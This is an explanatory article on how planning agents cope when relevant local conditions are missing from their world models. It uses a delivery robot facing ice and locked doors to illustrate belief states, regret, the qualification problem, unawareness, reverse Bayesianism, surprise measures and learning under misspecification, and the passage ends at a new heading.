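# Planning when relevant local conditions are missing from an agent's model

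## How a planning agent represents its situation

Planning, in artificial intelligence and robotics, means choosing actions by predicting what they will do. The predictions come from a model of the world, and every model leaves things out. Most omissions are harmless. For example, a robot that carries parcels does not need to know the colour of the walls. Other omitted conditions determine whether an action works, such as a floor that is wet this morning, a door that someone has locked, or a file that another program changed a minute ago. Such a condition is a *local variable*. It holds at one place and one time, so an agent cannot infer it from general knowledge of floors, doors or files, and learns of it only by observing it or being told.

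Several fields study what happens to plans when the model lacks a relevant variable of this kind. Researchers in AI and operations research attach probabilities to hidden conditions. Control engineers design machines that tolerate errors in the equations describing them. Formal verification researchers prove properties of a system from a model of it, and the proofs apply to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. These fields share a few terms, which one example can introduce.

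### A robot and a courtyard

A delivery robot has to take a parcel from one building to another. Crossing the courtyard between them takes 2 minutes. If there is ice in the courtyard, the robot falls and the trip takes 42 minutes. An indoor route takes 6 minutes whatever the weather. The robot can also spend 1 minute checking for ice and then choose a route. There is ice on 5% of days.

| Choice | No ice (95% of days) | Ice (5% of days) |
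|---|---|---|
| Cross the courtyard | 2 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Go indoors | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Check, then choose | 1 minute plus the chosen route | 1 minute plus the chosen route |

By these figures, crossing without a check takes an average of 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 42 = 1.9 + 2.1 = 4 minutes. Although ice is rare, icy days account for more than half of that average.

If the designers leave ice out of the robot's model, crossing has only one outcome, and the robot predicts that it will take 2 minutes every day. This is right on 19 days out of 20, so a few weeks of successful deliveries would do little to reveal the omission. The omission doesn't change the ranking of the two routes, since the expected time for crossing is 2 minutes without ice in the model and 4 with it, and both are less than the other route's 6. But the robot has no reason to check for ice, because its model doesn't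 include the possibility. Anyone waiting for the parcel also gets a 2-minute forecast that is wrong by 40 minutes about one day in twenty.

### State, observation and action

Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agents and Environments*, define an agent broadly as something that acts in an environment. A person, a robot and a trading program all qualify. At each moment, the environment is in some *state*. Sensors turn part of that state into an *observation*, the agent picks an *action*, and the action helps produce the next state. Then the cycle repeats.

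An agent may not know exactly what its commands will do or what state its environment is in. A robot commanded to travel due east at 1 metre per second will go roughly east at roughly that speed. Poole and Mackworth also describe a household program that orders 12 rolls of paper at $2.10 and may get none, because the shop has run out or the price has changed. Their chapter *Agent Design Space* (2023) calls an environment *fully observable* if the agent can tell the state from what it senses, and *partially observable* if many states could have produced the same reading or if the reading is misleading. A delivery robot looking down a corridor cannot tell who is behind the doors. Likewise, the courtyard is only partially observable to a robot whose camera cannot distinguish wet paving from frozen paving.

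### The world model

A *world model* is the agent's representation of which states are possible and how its actions change them. An incomplete model can still be useful. *Acting with Reasoning*, a section in the second edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, gives the example of a route on a map, which helps a traveller without specifying every step. It also describes the extreme case of *dead reckoning*, in which a robot ignores its sensors and works out its position only from its past commands. If a wheel slips or is slightly the wrong size, the error accumulates until the estimate is worthless.

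How a builder writes down such a model matters a good deal when conditions are omitted. Nau's (2025) lecture slides on planning, *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, use a standard notation. The builder lists some objects (a robot, containers, loading docks) and some *state variables*, such as where the robot is and what it carries. A state assigns a value to each variable. An action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and *effects*, which change some of the values. For example, to move from one dock to another, the robot must be at the first dock and the two docks must be adjacent. Afterwards the robot is at the second dock, and every variable not listed in the effects keeps its old value.

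Two real situations that differ only in a variable the model leaves out are the same state in the model. For example, a robot whose model has no variable for ice represents an icy courtyard and a dry one as the same state. Nau advises builders to include only the objects that matter at the current level of abstraction. This is sensible and probably unavoidable, but the builder has to judge what matters before the robot starts operating.

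Whether an action looks random also depends on what the model contains. *Planning for Contingencies* (Pryor and Collins, 1996) gives the example of a soft-drink machine that works intermittently. The outcome is random to a planner that does not know how the machine works, but a planner that did know might predict it exactly. Similarly, crossing the courtyard is a 95-to-5 gamble for a robot that cannot see the ice but perfectly predictable for one that can.

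### Fixed plans and policies

The oldest form of plan is a sequence of actions. Nau gives the example of a service robot that has to fetch an object by going to the hall, going to room 1, taking the object, going to room 2 and putting it down. He notes that the gripper may slip on the doorknob, the door may be locked, or the robot may enter the wrong room. Somebody may also place a different object on the robot, so it can't pick up the right one, or place the right one there, which makes the trip to room 1 unnecessary.

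The alternative to a fixed plan is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may face. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) adopted policies on the ground that a sequence of actions will seldom run as expected when effects are uncertain. In the courtyard example, "cross" is a fixed plan, while "check for ice, then go indoors if there is any and cross if there is none" is a policy. A fixed plan is also a policy, but one that ignores observations, so the best policy is in principle at least as good as the best fixed plan, although it is usually much harder to find.

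A complete policy specifies an action for every state in the agent's model. If a robot's model has no variable for ice, its policy can be complete and still contain no instruction about ice.

### Belief states

If the current observation does not determine the state, the right action may also depend on earlier observations. Because a full history grows without limit, an agent usually keeps a *belief state* instead, which is a probability distribution over the states it may be in, given everything it has seen and done. (Poole and Mackworth use the term more loosely, for whatever the agent remembers.) Kaelbling and colleagues explain why a single best guess is not enough in general. A robot might be almost sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. If it acted only on the more likely of the two, it would have no reason to stop and read a sign to find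 out which floor it was on.

They illustrate the updating with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal and looks different; the other three look alike. A command to move east or west works with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the robot the opposite way, and a robot that runs into the end of the row stays put. At the start, the robot is equally likely to be on any of the three ordinary squares. It moves east. Before it looks, its probabilities of being on the four squares, from first to fourth, are about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. It then looks and does not see the goal, which rules out the third square. The other three probabilities are scaled up to sum to 1: 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After one more move east without sight of the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot is now fairly confident that it is on the fourth square, though no single observation distinguished that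 square from the other two.

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a properly computed belief state is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that once the agent has it, the rest of the history adds no information about the current state. Computing it properly requires a correct model. The update shifts probability among the states in the model and cannot give any to a state that the model lacks. A robot with ice in its model starts the day with a probability of 0.05 on ice, and a check raises or lowers that probability. If the model leaves out ice, the courtyard has only one possible condition, so the robot starts the day certain of it.

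In agents built on language models, a text-generating neural network picks the actions. These agents run the same loop, usually without an explicit belief state, and work from a growing text log of what they did and saw. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, argue that two logs which justify identical probabilities can lead to different actions because their wording differs. They added a separate program that keeps the probabilities and shows the language model only those. This improved results on the two problems they tried, but in both they gave the program a model of the hidden states, so the experiments did not test what happens when that model leaves out a state.

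### Feedback

*Feedback* means choosing each action based on the measured results of earlier ones. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2025) uses this idea to distinguish planning from acting. Planning is an "open-loop" search through predicted states, while acting is "closed-loop", with the agent continually comparing what it expected with what it observes. A complete plan may be enough in a setting as regular as a production line. In open settings, where some events are hard to model, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso expect plans to fail and treat replanning as a normal part of the design.

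In one common arrangement, the *receding horizon*, the agent plans from its current state up to a cut-off, carries out one or more of the planned actions, observes where it has ended up, and plans again. It does not need a complete list of what might go wrong, which helps because Ghallab and colleagues accept that the planner may not know all the contingencies in advance. They also warn that the procedure can take the agent into a situation from which it can no longer reach the goal.

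The courtyard example shows why the timing of feedback matters. If the robot's measurements first differ from the prediction when it falls, feedback helps it recover, but the 40 minutes are still lost. If the robot instead measures wheel slip over the first half metre, it may turn back in time even though its model contains no ice, because the wheels are not behaving as the model predicted.

### Regret, and the choice of a benchmark

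Researchers often judge how well an agent copes with what it does not know by comparing it with a benchmark. *Regret* is how far the agent's result falls short of that of a stated benchmark policy. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2020), in the *Introduction* to *Bandit Algorithms*, define it as the benchmark's total expected reward over some number of rounds minus the learner's. If there is a set of benchmark policies, called the *competitor class*, regret is the largest such difference over the set.

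A regret figure means little unless one knows what the benchmark policy could observe and which actions it could take. The robot that crosses every day without checking behaves identically in the following three comparisons, but its regret, measured in minutes lost instead of reward, differs. Against a policy of always going indoors, its expected regret is negative, since it averages 4 minutes and the indoor policy averages 6. Against a policy of always crossing, its regret is exactly zero, however often it falls. Against a colleague who looks out of the window each morning and picks the better route, its regret is positive and grows with every icy day.

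The theorems depend on the same choice. Lattimore and Szepesvári study *bandit problems*, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only the reward of the one it picked. In a simple case, each action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with a fixed, unknown probability, and the learner's regret is how far its expected total reward falls short of always playing the best single action. In the worst case, every learner's regret grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. Some learners achieve that rate, so their regret per round shrinks towards zero. Guarantees are still possible after dropping nearly all assumptions about where the rewards come from, but they are relative to a weak benchmark, usually the best constant choice. For the courtyard, that is the better of "always cross" and "always indoors", and the robot that falls once every twenty days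 already meets it.

In a bandit problem, the agent's current choice also has no effect on its later options, so a robot that could break a wheel on the ice does not fit this model.

### What classical planning took for granted

Early planning programs, from STRIPS in 1971 onwards, avoided these difficulties by making simplifying assumptions. Pryor and Collins list three assumptions of these "classical" planners: the planner knows all the initial conditions, every action has a fully predictable outcome, and only the planner's own actions change anything. Ice in the courtyard violates all three assumptions. The robot does not know whether the ice is there, so it cannot predict how the crossing will end, and the water froze overnight without the robot doing anything.

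The assumptions made it possible to prove that a planner would find a correct plan whenever one existed. Pryor and Collins allow that making these assumptions can also save effort in practice, if there is little uncertainty or if recovering from a failure is easy. Nau also accepts them where errors are infrequent and have no severe consequences. The courtyard meets only the first of Nau's conditions, because ice is infrequent but a fall makes the trip 21 times as long.

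Later approaches relax the assumptions in different ways. Pryor and Collins's program, Cassandra, builds plans with branches for different contingencies, but it requires all sources of uncertainty and all their possible outcomes to be known. Kaelbling and colleagues let both the state and the effects of actions be uncertain, but start from "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics". Either method could handle ice well if the model included it. If it doesn't, the designers cannot honestly promise delivery in 2 minutes. They may be able to promise something else, such as a limit on the delay or a safe stop after the fall, but that would also depend on assumptions about the courtyard.

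## What it means for a variable to be unmodelled

A robot may fall on ice because its sensors could not detect the ice, or because its model does not include ice. A better sensor helps only in the first case, because a robot without ice in its model cannot interpret the extra reading.

Both robots lack local knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge of general rules from knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. He was writing about economies, and argued that no central planner could gather all knowledge of the second kind, because it is scattered among the people on the spot. "Local" describes how an agent can learn a variable's value, not whether the agent's model contains the variable.

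### Four kinds of ignorance about ice

Suppose the model includes ice and the robot knows that it occurs on 5% of days, but the camera cannot detect it from the doorway. Ice is then an *unobserved variable*: the model contains it, but the sensors do not report it directly. The robot can still work out what to do by comparing average times. Crossing takes 4 minutes, while checking and then choosing takes 1 + 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 6 = 3.2 minutes, so the robot should check every day.

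A robot may also have ice in its model without knowing how often it occurs. If *q* is the fraction of icy days, crossing takes 2 + 40*q* minutes on average, checking first takes 3 + 4*q*, and going indoors takes 6. Crossing is best if *q* is below 1/36 (about 2.8%), checking is best between that and 75%, and going indoors is best above 75%. The robot therefore needs only a rough estimate of *q*, which it can get by counting icy mornings, but it collects no data on ice if it always goes indoors without checking.

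Ice is an *unmodelled variable* if it affects the trip but does not appear in the robot's model. The robot may still know that its model is incomplete. For example, its designers could add a catch-all outcome, "something else goes wrong in the courtyard", with a rough probability. The robot could then allow extra time or drive slowly for the first few metres. It could not check for ice, because the model does not link the catch-all to anything specific to look for.

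The robot and its designers may also never have thought of ice. In that case the model has no catch-all either, and until the robot falls, it has the same beliefs as a robot whose courtyard never freezes.

### The qualification problem

Designers cannot avoid unmodelled variables by trying to list everything an action requires, as the computer scientist John McCarthy explained in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977). His example is the rule that if people get into a boat on one shore, propel it to another and get out, they will be on the other shore. The rule is false if the boat leaks or has no oars. A designer can add those conditions, but a critic can always demand another, down to "some other event that no-one has previously thought of". McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*.

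The best-known example of an unmodelled variable is a potato in the tailpipe that keeps a car from starting. Tenenberg and Weber, in *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem*, credit the example to McCarthy and distinguish several difficulties it raises. It may be impossible to list every condition that must hold for the car to start. A complete list might be too long to use. Even if the list were short, the agent would have to confirm every item before acting, whereas drivers do not inspect the battery and the fuel pump each time they turn the key.

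People act anyway, by assuming that things are normal unless they have a reason to think otherwise. Researchers call this *default reasoning*. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* describes the general form of a default rule as drawing a conclusion when certain facts are present and certain others are absent. An airline database works this way if it reports no direct flight from Detroit to Bologna because it has no record of one.

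McCarthy's own version, in *Circumscription*, begins with the rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. The program then conjectures that the only things preventing the crossing are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If it has no fact about a leak, it concludes that the boat is usable, and it withdraws that conclusion if a leak is later added to its facts. Ordinary logic does not allow this withdrawal, because a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added.

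Default reasoning lets an agent act without a complete list of possible obstacles, and determines what the agent should retract when it learns of one. The assumption that conditions are normal may still be false. McCarthy notes that a river-crossing puzzle conventionally has no bridge or leak unless one is mentioned, but someone at a real river should treat a conclusion drawn by default as a hypothesis. A cautious program might look for more facts before acting on it.

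McCarthy also considered the suggestion that probabilities would solve the problem, since a sea monster is very unlikely to swallow the boat. He replied that people normally settle on the ordinary interpretation first, without listing possibilities such as a sea monster and assigning them probabilities. Probabilities do help with unseen ice and with ice of unknown frequency, because ice is already among the listed possibilities.

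Default rules also fail in combination. Tenenberg and Weber point out that "the car will start" is a reasonable default on any one morning. Applied to every future morning, it implies that the battery will never die, so there is no reason to own jump leads.

### Why unawareness is hard to model

Economists met the same difficulty in contract theory, because people cannot write terms for events they have not foreseen. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini give the example of someone who has a house built and never considers that city regulations might forbid the planned driveway. This person does not know about the regulations, and does not know that they do not know. Dekel and colleagues call someone "unaware" of a possibility if it has not occurred to them, as the possibility of AIDS had not occurred to a doctor fifty years earlier.

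The standard model of knowledge starts with a set of states, Ω. An *event* is a set of states. "There is ice", for example, is the set of all states with ice. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that event E has occurred, and U(E) is the set in which it is unaware of E. Dekel and colleagues place three conditions on unawareness:

- *Plausibility*: an agent that is unaware of an event does not know that it has occurred, and does not know that it does not know.
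- *KU introspection*: an agent never knows that it is unaware of a specific event. It may know that it is missing something, but not that it is missing ice.
- *AU introspection*: an agent that is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

They then add *necessitation*, the standard condition that the agent always knows whatever is true in every state (K(Ω) = Ω).

These four premises cannot all hold if the agent is unaware of anything. Suppose that the robot is unaware of ice. By AU introspection, it is unaware of being unaware of ice. Plausibility applies to that second unawareness too, so the robot does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of ice. But by KU introspection, "the robot does not know that it is unaware of ice" is true in every state. The robot therefore fails to know something that is true in every state, which contradicts necessitation. With ¬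 for "not", the whole derivation is:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

The natural response is to give up necessitation, since an agent that has never thought of ice may have no view on "either there is ice or there isn't". Dekel and colleagues tried a much weaker premise, that an agent aware of a statement knows the trivial truths about it, such as "if there is ice, there is ice". Even with this premise, an agent that is unaware of one thing must be unaware of everything and know nothing.

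They trace the problem to two assumptions in the standard model, that every statement is either true or false in every state, and that whether an agent knows a statement depends only on the set of states in which it is true. They find it more natural to drop the first. A state in the standard model has to serve as both the analyst's description of the world and the agent's, and the agent's should be less complete. In the states that the robot considers, "there is ice" should be neither true nor false. An example in their appendix shows that a model with such incomplete states avoids the result, although they do not claim that the model is useful for studying decisions.

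Two papers dispute the conclusion. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that an agent with real gaps in its awareness violates necessitation anyway, so necessitation cannot count against the standard model, and proposes a revised version that permits unawareness. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, distinguish three notions of awareness and argue that standard models can represent at least two of them. These objections concern the premises and the meaning of "aware", and do not affect the short derivation above. A designer who accepts the premises needs two sets of states, one for what can happen in the courtyard and a coarser one for what the robot can consider.

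### Revising beliefs after a discovery

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, ask what an agent should believe after it discovers a new possibility. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot determine this, because it only moves probability among states already in the model, and a state that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

Karni and Vierø build the agent's states from the actions and results it is aware of. A state specifies what each action would lead to. With two actions and two possible results there are 2 × 2 = 4 states, and discovering a third result raises the number to 9. An agent can also discover a new action, as the inventors of sound recording did. It can also learn that a known action may have a known result it had thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, without realising that the water bred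 the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever.

Karni and Vierø's rule for all three kinds of discovery is that the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the robot believes that crossing takes 1.5 minutes when the courtyard is empty, on 80% of days, and 4 minutes when it is crowded, on the other 20%. The average is still 2 minutes. Then the robot falls and learns that a crossing can take 42 minutes. If it now gives ice a probability of 0.05, an empty courtyard gets 0.76 and a crowded one gets 0.19. If it gives ice 0.20, an empty courtyard gets 0.64 and a crowded one gets 0.16. Either way, an empty courtyard remains four times as probable as a crowded one. They call this "reverse Bayesianism" because probability moves proportionally from the old states to the new one, whereas ordinary updating moves it proportionally from a ruled-out state to those that remain.

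The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. This number matters most in the courtyard, because the robot should check before crossing only if it estimates that ice forms on more than about 2.8% of days. Karni and Vierø reply, correctly, that ordinary Bayesian theory does not supply the initial probabilities either. But designers can usually base those on past data before the first trip, while this robot has to estimate the probability of ice after a single fall.

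The proportional rule assumes that the discovery leaves the agent's preferences about the old states unchanged. This may fail if the discovery changes the meaning of old evidence. For example, the robot may realise that its wheels were slipping on some of the days it had classed as crowded, in which case the 4-to-1 ratio would be wrong. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relaxed the theory by allowing a discovery to rule out states that the agent had thought possible.

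Under reverse Bayesianism, the agent also gets no warning before the fall, because until then it plans as though its list of states were complete. Karni and Vierø describe a different model, by Kochov, in which the agent knows its view may be incomplete. This agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of one, and revises the set as its picture of the situation becomes more precise.

### When an omission does no harm

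An agent can safely leave a variable out of its model if the variable never changes which action is best or any prediction that the plan relies on. For example, a robot that carries parcels can ignore the colour of the walls, though it would need to include it if its job were painting them.

Ice passes the first test only under some conditions. If the robot can only cross or go indoors, omitting ice from its model affects only the delivery forecast. If the robot can also check for ice, the omission adds an average of 0.8 minutes a day (4 minutes instead of 3.2). If the indoor route took 3 minutes instead of 6, a robot without ice in its model would choose the wrong route even if it couldn't check. Whether an omission is harmful therefore depends on what other actions are available, and adding an action or a shortcut may make a harmless omission harmful.

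A model's internal state may keep everything needed to predict future observations and still discard distinctions that matter for choosing an action. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) draws on established theory to make this point about models that a neural network learns from data. For example, suppose ice and water look identical to a robot from a doorway. A model that only has to predict the view from there can ignore the difference and still predict accurately, although the difference determines whether the robot falls.

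An agent can also leave a condition out of its model and still allow for its average effect. Tenenberg and Weber propose this as an answer to the qualification problem. The agent records how often a car starts, say 95% of the time, instead of listing everything that might stop it from starting. The remaining 5% covers dead batteries, potatoes in the tailpipe and every other cause, including ones nobody has thought of. The agent can refine the figure where it has data, perhaps to 70% in cold weather and 90% in cold weather with extra-strength antifreeze. The agent also avoids the absurd conclusion that the car will always start, since the chance of two successful starts in a row is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

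That multiplication assumes that the starts are independent, as Tenenberg and Weber note. Omitted conditions often break this assumption, because they persist from one attempt to the next.

### The locked door

Suppose a robot's model gives each attempt to open a door a 0.9 probability of success, independently of earlier attempts. In reality, 10% of doors are locked and never open, and the others open every time.

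| Event | Probability in the model | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| The first attempt succeeds | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The first two attempts fail | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| The first three attempts fail | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| The next attempt succeeds after a failure | 0.9 | 0 |

The model is exactly right about first attempts, so data on first attempts alone would never reveal its error. But its probability of three failures in a row is wrong by a factor of 100. Changing the success rate would not fix this, because no single rate for independent attempts fits both the first attempt and the later ones. A class of models that does not contain the true process, like this one, is called *misspecified*.

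Whether this matters depends on what the robot does after a failure. If it tries each door once and then goes to another entrance, it never uses the wrong predictions, and omitting locks is harmless. Suppose instead that it can retry, that each attempt takes 10 seconds, and that the other entrance is a minute away. After a failure, the model predicts that the door will open within about 11 more seconds on average, so the robot tries again. The prediction is the same after every failure, because the model contains nothing that a failure could change, so the robot will keep trying a locked door indefinitely.

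Adding a variable for whether the door is locked, with a probability of 0.1, corrects this. After one failure, the probability that the door is locked rises to 1 and the robot leaves. The designers could get the same behaviour without a lock variable by recording a separate success rate, which would be zero, for attempts that follow a failure at the same door. But they would first have to suspect that the attempts were not independent, and let the robot retry often enough to find out.

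## Surprise, and whether it can be eliminated

When a robot keeps trying a locked door, each failure to open it had a probability of only 0.1 in the robot's model, but the robot's beliefs never change. Whether this counts as surprise depends on the definition. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 of them. Four senses matter for an agent whose model has gaps. An observation may be improbable under the model, it may change the agent's beliefs, it may be impossible under the model, or the agent may lose more than it planned for.

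### Improbable observations and changed beliefs

*Surprisal* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what it then observed. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* describes it as the oldest measure of an event's predictability and probably the best justified mathematically. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. An event has a surprisal of 0 bits if the agent gave it a probability of 1, and 1 bit if the agent gave it a probability of 1/2. If a robot gives ice a probability of 5% and then finds ice, the surprisal is 4.3 bits.

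*Bayesian surprise* measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, Itti and Baldi (2009) argue that an observation, however rare, is surprising only if it substantially changes the observer's beliefs. They illustrate this with a television showing static, an example that *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls the "snow-screen paradox". Suppose the screen has 100 pixels, each black or white at random. Any particular pattern has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so every frame carries 100 bits of surprisal. But once viewers have realised that they are watching static, the next frame doesn't change their beliefs, so its Bayesian surprise is zero.

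The two measures can also rank the same event differently for different agents. Suppose one robot is certain that ice forms on 5% of days. An icy morning carries 4.3 bits of surprisal and leaves its belief about the frequency where it was. Another robot thinks the frequency is either 1% or 20%, with equal probability. It gives ice a probability of 10.5%, so an icy morning carries only 3.3 bits. Yet the same morning raises its probability for the 20% figure from 0.5 to 0.95, which is a Bayesian surprise of 0.72 bits. (Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow", which *Novelty or Surprise?* explains as a twofold change in the probability of a model.)

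Baldi and Itti (2010), in *Of bits and wows*, tested Bayesian surprise by using it to predict where people look in videos. It scored 0.7, where chance scores 0.5 and agreement between human viewers scores 0.8. They also found that it falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples an agent has learned from, which is a drawback if the world changes. A robot with ten years of records will hardly revise its estimate after one unusual morning, even if the climate has changed. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) calls this "posterior stubbornness", and criticises surprisal for equating improbability with a gain in knowledge.

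Modirshanechi and colleagues describe a measure that suits a changing world better. The *Bayes factor surprise* is the probability an agent starting afresh would give an observation, divided by the probability the agent gives it under its current beliefs. If a new robot would give ice a probability of 20% and an experienced robot gives it 1%, an icy morning scores 20. Suppose the experienced robot also believes that the climate has a 1% chance of changing on any given day. After the icy morning, it should put the probability that the climate has just changed at 17%, up from 1%, which it could not do if its model left out such changes.

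### Ruled-out observations and unplanned losses

If the agent's model gives an observation a probability of zero, the surprisal is infinite. Ordinary Bayesian updating also fails, because it would require dividing by zero. For example, a robot whose model allows only a 2-minute crossing can't update that model by Bayes' rule when a crossing takes 42 minutes. Its designers have to specify separately what it should do next.

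None of these measures accounts for how much harm an event does. Suppose a robot's model leaves out rain damage, and the robot has no sensor for it. The robot correctly forecasts a downpour, carries a cardboard box through it, and delivers a ruined parcel on time. Every reading was about as probable as the robot expected, so it was never surprised. Conversely, a robot might meet a peacock in a corridor and drive past it. The peacock may have had almost no probability in the robot's model, but the delivery is unaffected.

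### Entropy and divergence

An agent's average surprisal has two parts, and learning can remove only one of them. Suppose outcome *i* has true probability *pᵢ* and the agent believes that its probability is *qᵢ*. The average surprisal is −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *qᵢ*. Adding and subtracting Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ* splits this into

−Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *qᵢ* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ* + Σ *pᵢ* log₂ (*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*)

The term −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ* is the *entropy*, the average surprisal of an agent that knows the true probabilities. The other term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the true probabilities and the believed ones. It is zero if the beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. (Bayesian surprise is the same kind of divergence, taken between the agent's new beliefs and its old ones.)

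With ice on 5% of days, the entropy is 0.286 bits a day. The table gives the result for robots with different beliefs.

| Believed frequency of ice | Surprisal on an icy day | Average surprisal per day | Excess over entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (correct) | 4.3 bits | 0.286 bits | 0 |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.346 bits | 0.060 bits |
| 0.1% | 10.0 bits | 0.500 bits | 0.213 bits |
| 20% | 2.3 bits | 0.422 bits | 0.136 bits |
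| 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

A robot with a larger excess can still make the better decision. Checking for ice is worthwhile if ice forms on more than about 2.8% of days. The robot that believes the chance of ice is 20% therefore checks, which is the right choice. The robot that believes it is 1% crosses without checking and loses an average of 0.8 minutes a day, even though its forecasts are better, with less than half the excess.

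Entropy also depends on what the agent can observe. Suppose the temperature falls below freezing on 10% of nights, and ice forms on half of those nights and on no others. A robot with a thermometer is certain there is no ice on nine mornings out of ten and has 1 bit of entropy on the tenth. Its average surprisal about ice is therefore 0.1 bits, compared with 0.286 without the thermometer. But the robot also observes the thermometer's readings, which carry 0.469 bits on average. The thermometer improves the robot's decisions while raising its total surprisal to 0.569 bits a day, so low surprisal is a poor goal in itself.

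### Learning when the true model is in the class

An agent that doesn't know the true probabilities can give each of a set of candidate models a prior weight and predict with their weighted average. After each observation, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the models that predicted it well. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) describes what this achieves if one of the candidates is true.

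Let *w* be the prior weight of the true model. The agent's weighted average includes *w* times the true model's probability for any sequence of observations, and the other candidates can only add to that, so the agent gives every sequence at least *w* times its true probability. Taking logarithms shows that the agent's total surprisal is at most ln(1/*w*) nats higher than that of an agent that knew the truth from the start. For *w* = 1/1000, the limit is 6.9 nats, or about 10 bits, over the agent's whole life.

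For example, suppose a robot gives a weight of 1/1000 to the true frequency of 5% and 999/1000 to a frequency of 1%. At first it predicts almost exactly like a robot that is certain of 1%, so its excess surprise averages about 0.060 bits a day. Evidence for the true model accumulates at the same average rate. After about 167 days, this evidence has typically offset the initial 10-bit disadvantage, and the excess then fades away. A robot that could not learn would accumulate another 10 bits of excess surprise every 167 days.

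The bound grows slowly as more models are considered. If the weights are equal, doubling the number of candidates adds 1 bit, and a million candidates add at most 20 bits. Hutter goes further and recommends a scheme by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of machine prediction. The scheme in effect includes every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer can calculate its predictions exactly, so it serves as an ideal to approximate.

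If the unknown is a continuous quantity, such as a frequency that could be any number between 0 and 1, the total excess no longer has a fixed limit. Hutter shows that it grows with the logarithm of the number of observations, by about half a bit per doubling when there is one such quantity, so the excess per day still shrinks towards zero.

Bad luck, such as a run of misleading winters, could also leave one robot with poor forecasts for years. The daily divergence between the true probabilities and a robot's predictions, summed over that robot's history, has an expected value of at most ln(1/*w*), but the sum for a particular robot can be larger. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives a simple argument that no more than one robot in a hundred can exceed a hundred times this bound. The paper also proves a tighter limit and constructs a pair of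 models for which unlucky agents exceed the average.

Good predictions also limit losses in Hutter's setting, where the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1. If an agent that knows the truth has an expected total loss of *L*, the learner's is at most (√*L* + √(2 ln(1/*w*)))². With *w* = 1/1000, a total of 100 for the informed agent means at most 188 for the learner, and a total of 10,000 means at most 10,757. But Hutter's learner predicts a sequence that it doesn't influence, and it sees every outcome regardless of what it chose, so the guarantee doesn't cover a robot that always goes indoors or one that breaks a wheel.

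### Learning when no model in the class is true

All of these bounds fail if the true model has no weight, because ln(1/*w*) grows without limit as *w* approaches zero. More data may not help. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proved that, under certain conditions, the agent's beliefs eventually concentrate on a particular set of the wrong models. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that, for more complex models, beliefs concentrate near the models with the smallest divergence from the truth.

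Suppose a robot's only candidate frequencies are 1% and 20%, and the true frequency is 5%. The divergence is 0.060 bits for 1% and 0.136 bits for 20%, so the robot becomes practically certain of 1%. Its excess surprise then averages 0.060 bits a day forever, or about 22 bits a year. The robot's beliefs don't reflect this error, because it keeps growing more confident in 1%.

Berk also found that beliefs may never settle. Suppose a door is open on half of all mornings, independently from day to day, and the robot considers only two possible rates, 25% and 75%. Both are equally far from the truth, so the balance of evidence between them wanders at random. The robot will alternate forever between being nearly certain of 25% and nearly certain of 75%.

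The locked door shows what happens when the form of the model is wrong. Suppose a robot tries each door up to three times and learns a single success rate, treating attempts as independent. As before, 10% of doors are locked and the rest open on the first try. The robot averages 0.9 successes and 0.3 failures per door, so it learns a success rate of 0.9/1.2 = 75%. This is too low for first attempts, which succeed 90% of the time, and too high for later ones, which never succeed. The original rate of 90% was exactly right for first attempts, but moving to 75% reduces the excess surprisal from 0.66 to 0.50 bits per door, the lowest this model can reach.

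A false model causes no lasting excess surprise if it is wrong only about things the agent never sees, as when the robot tries each door only once.

### A limit on the surprisal of one reading

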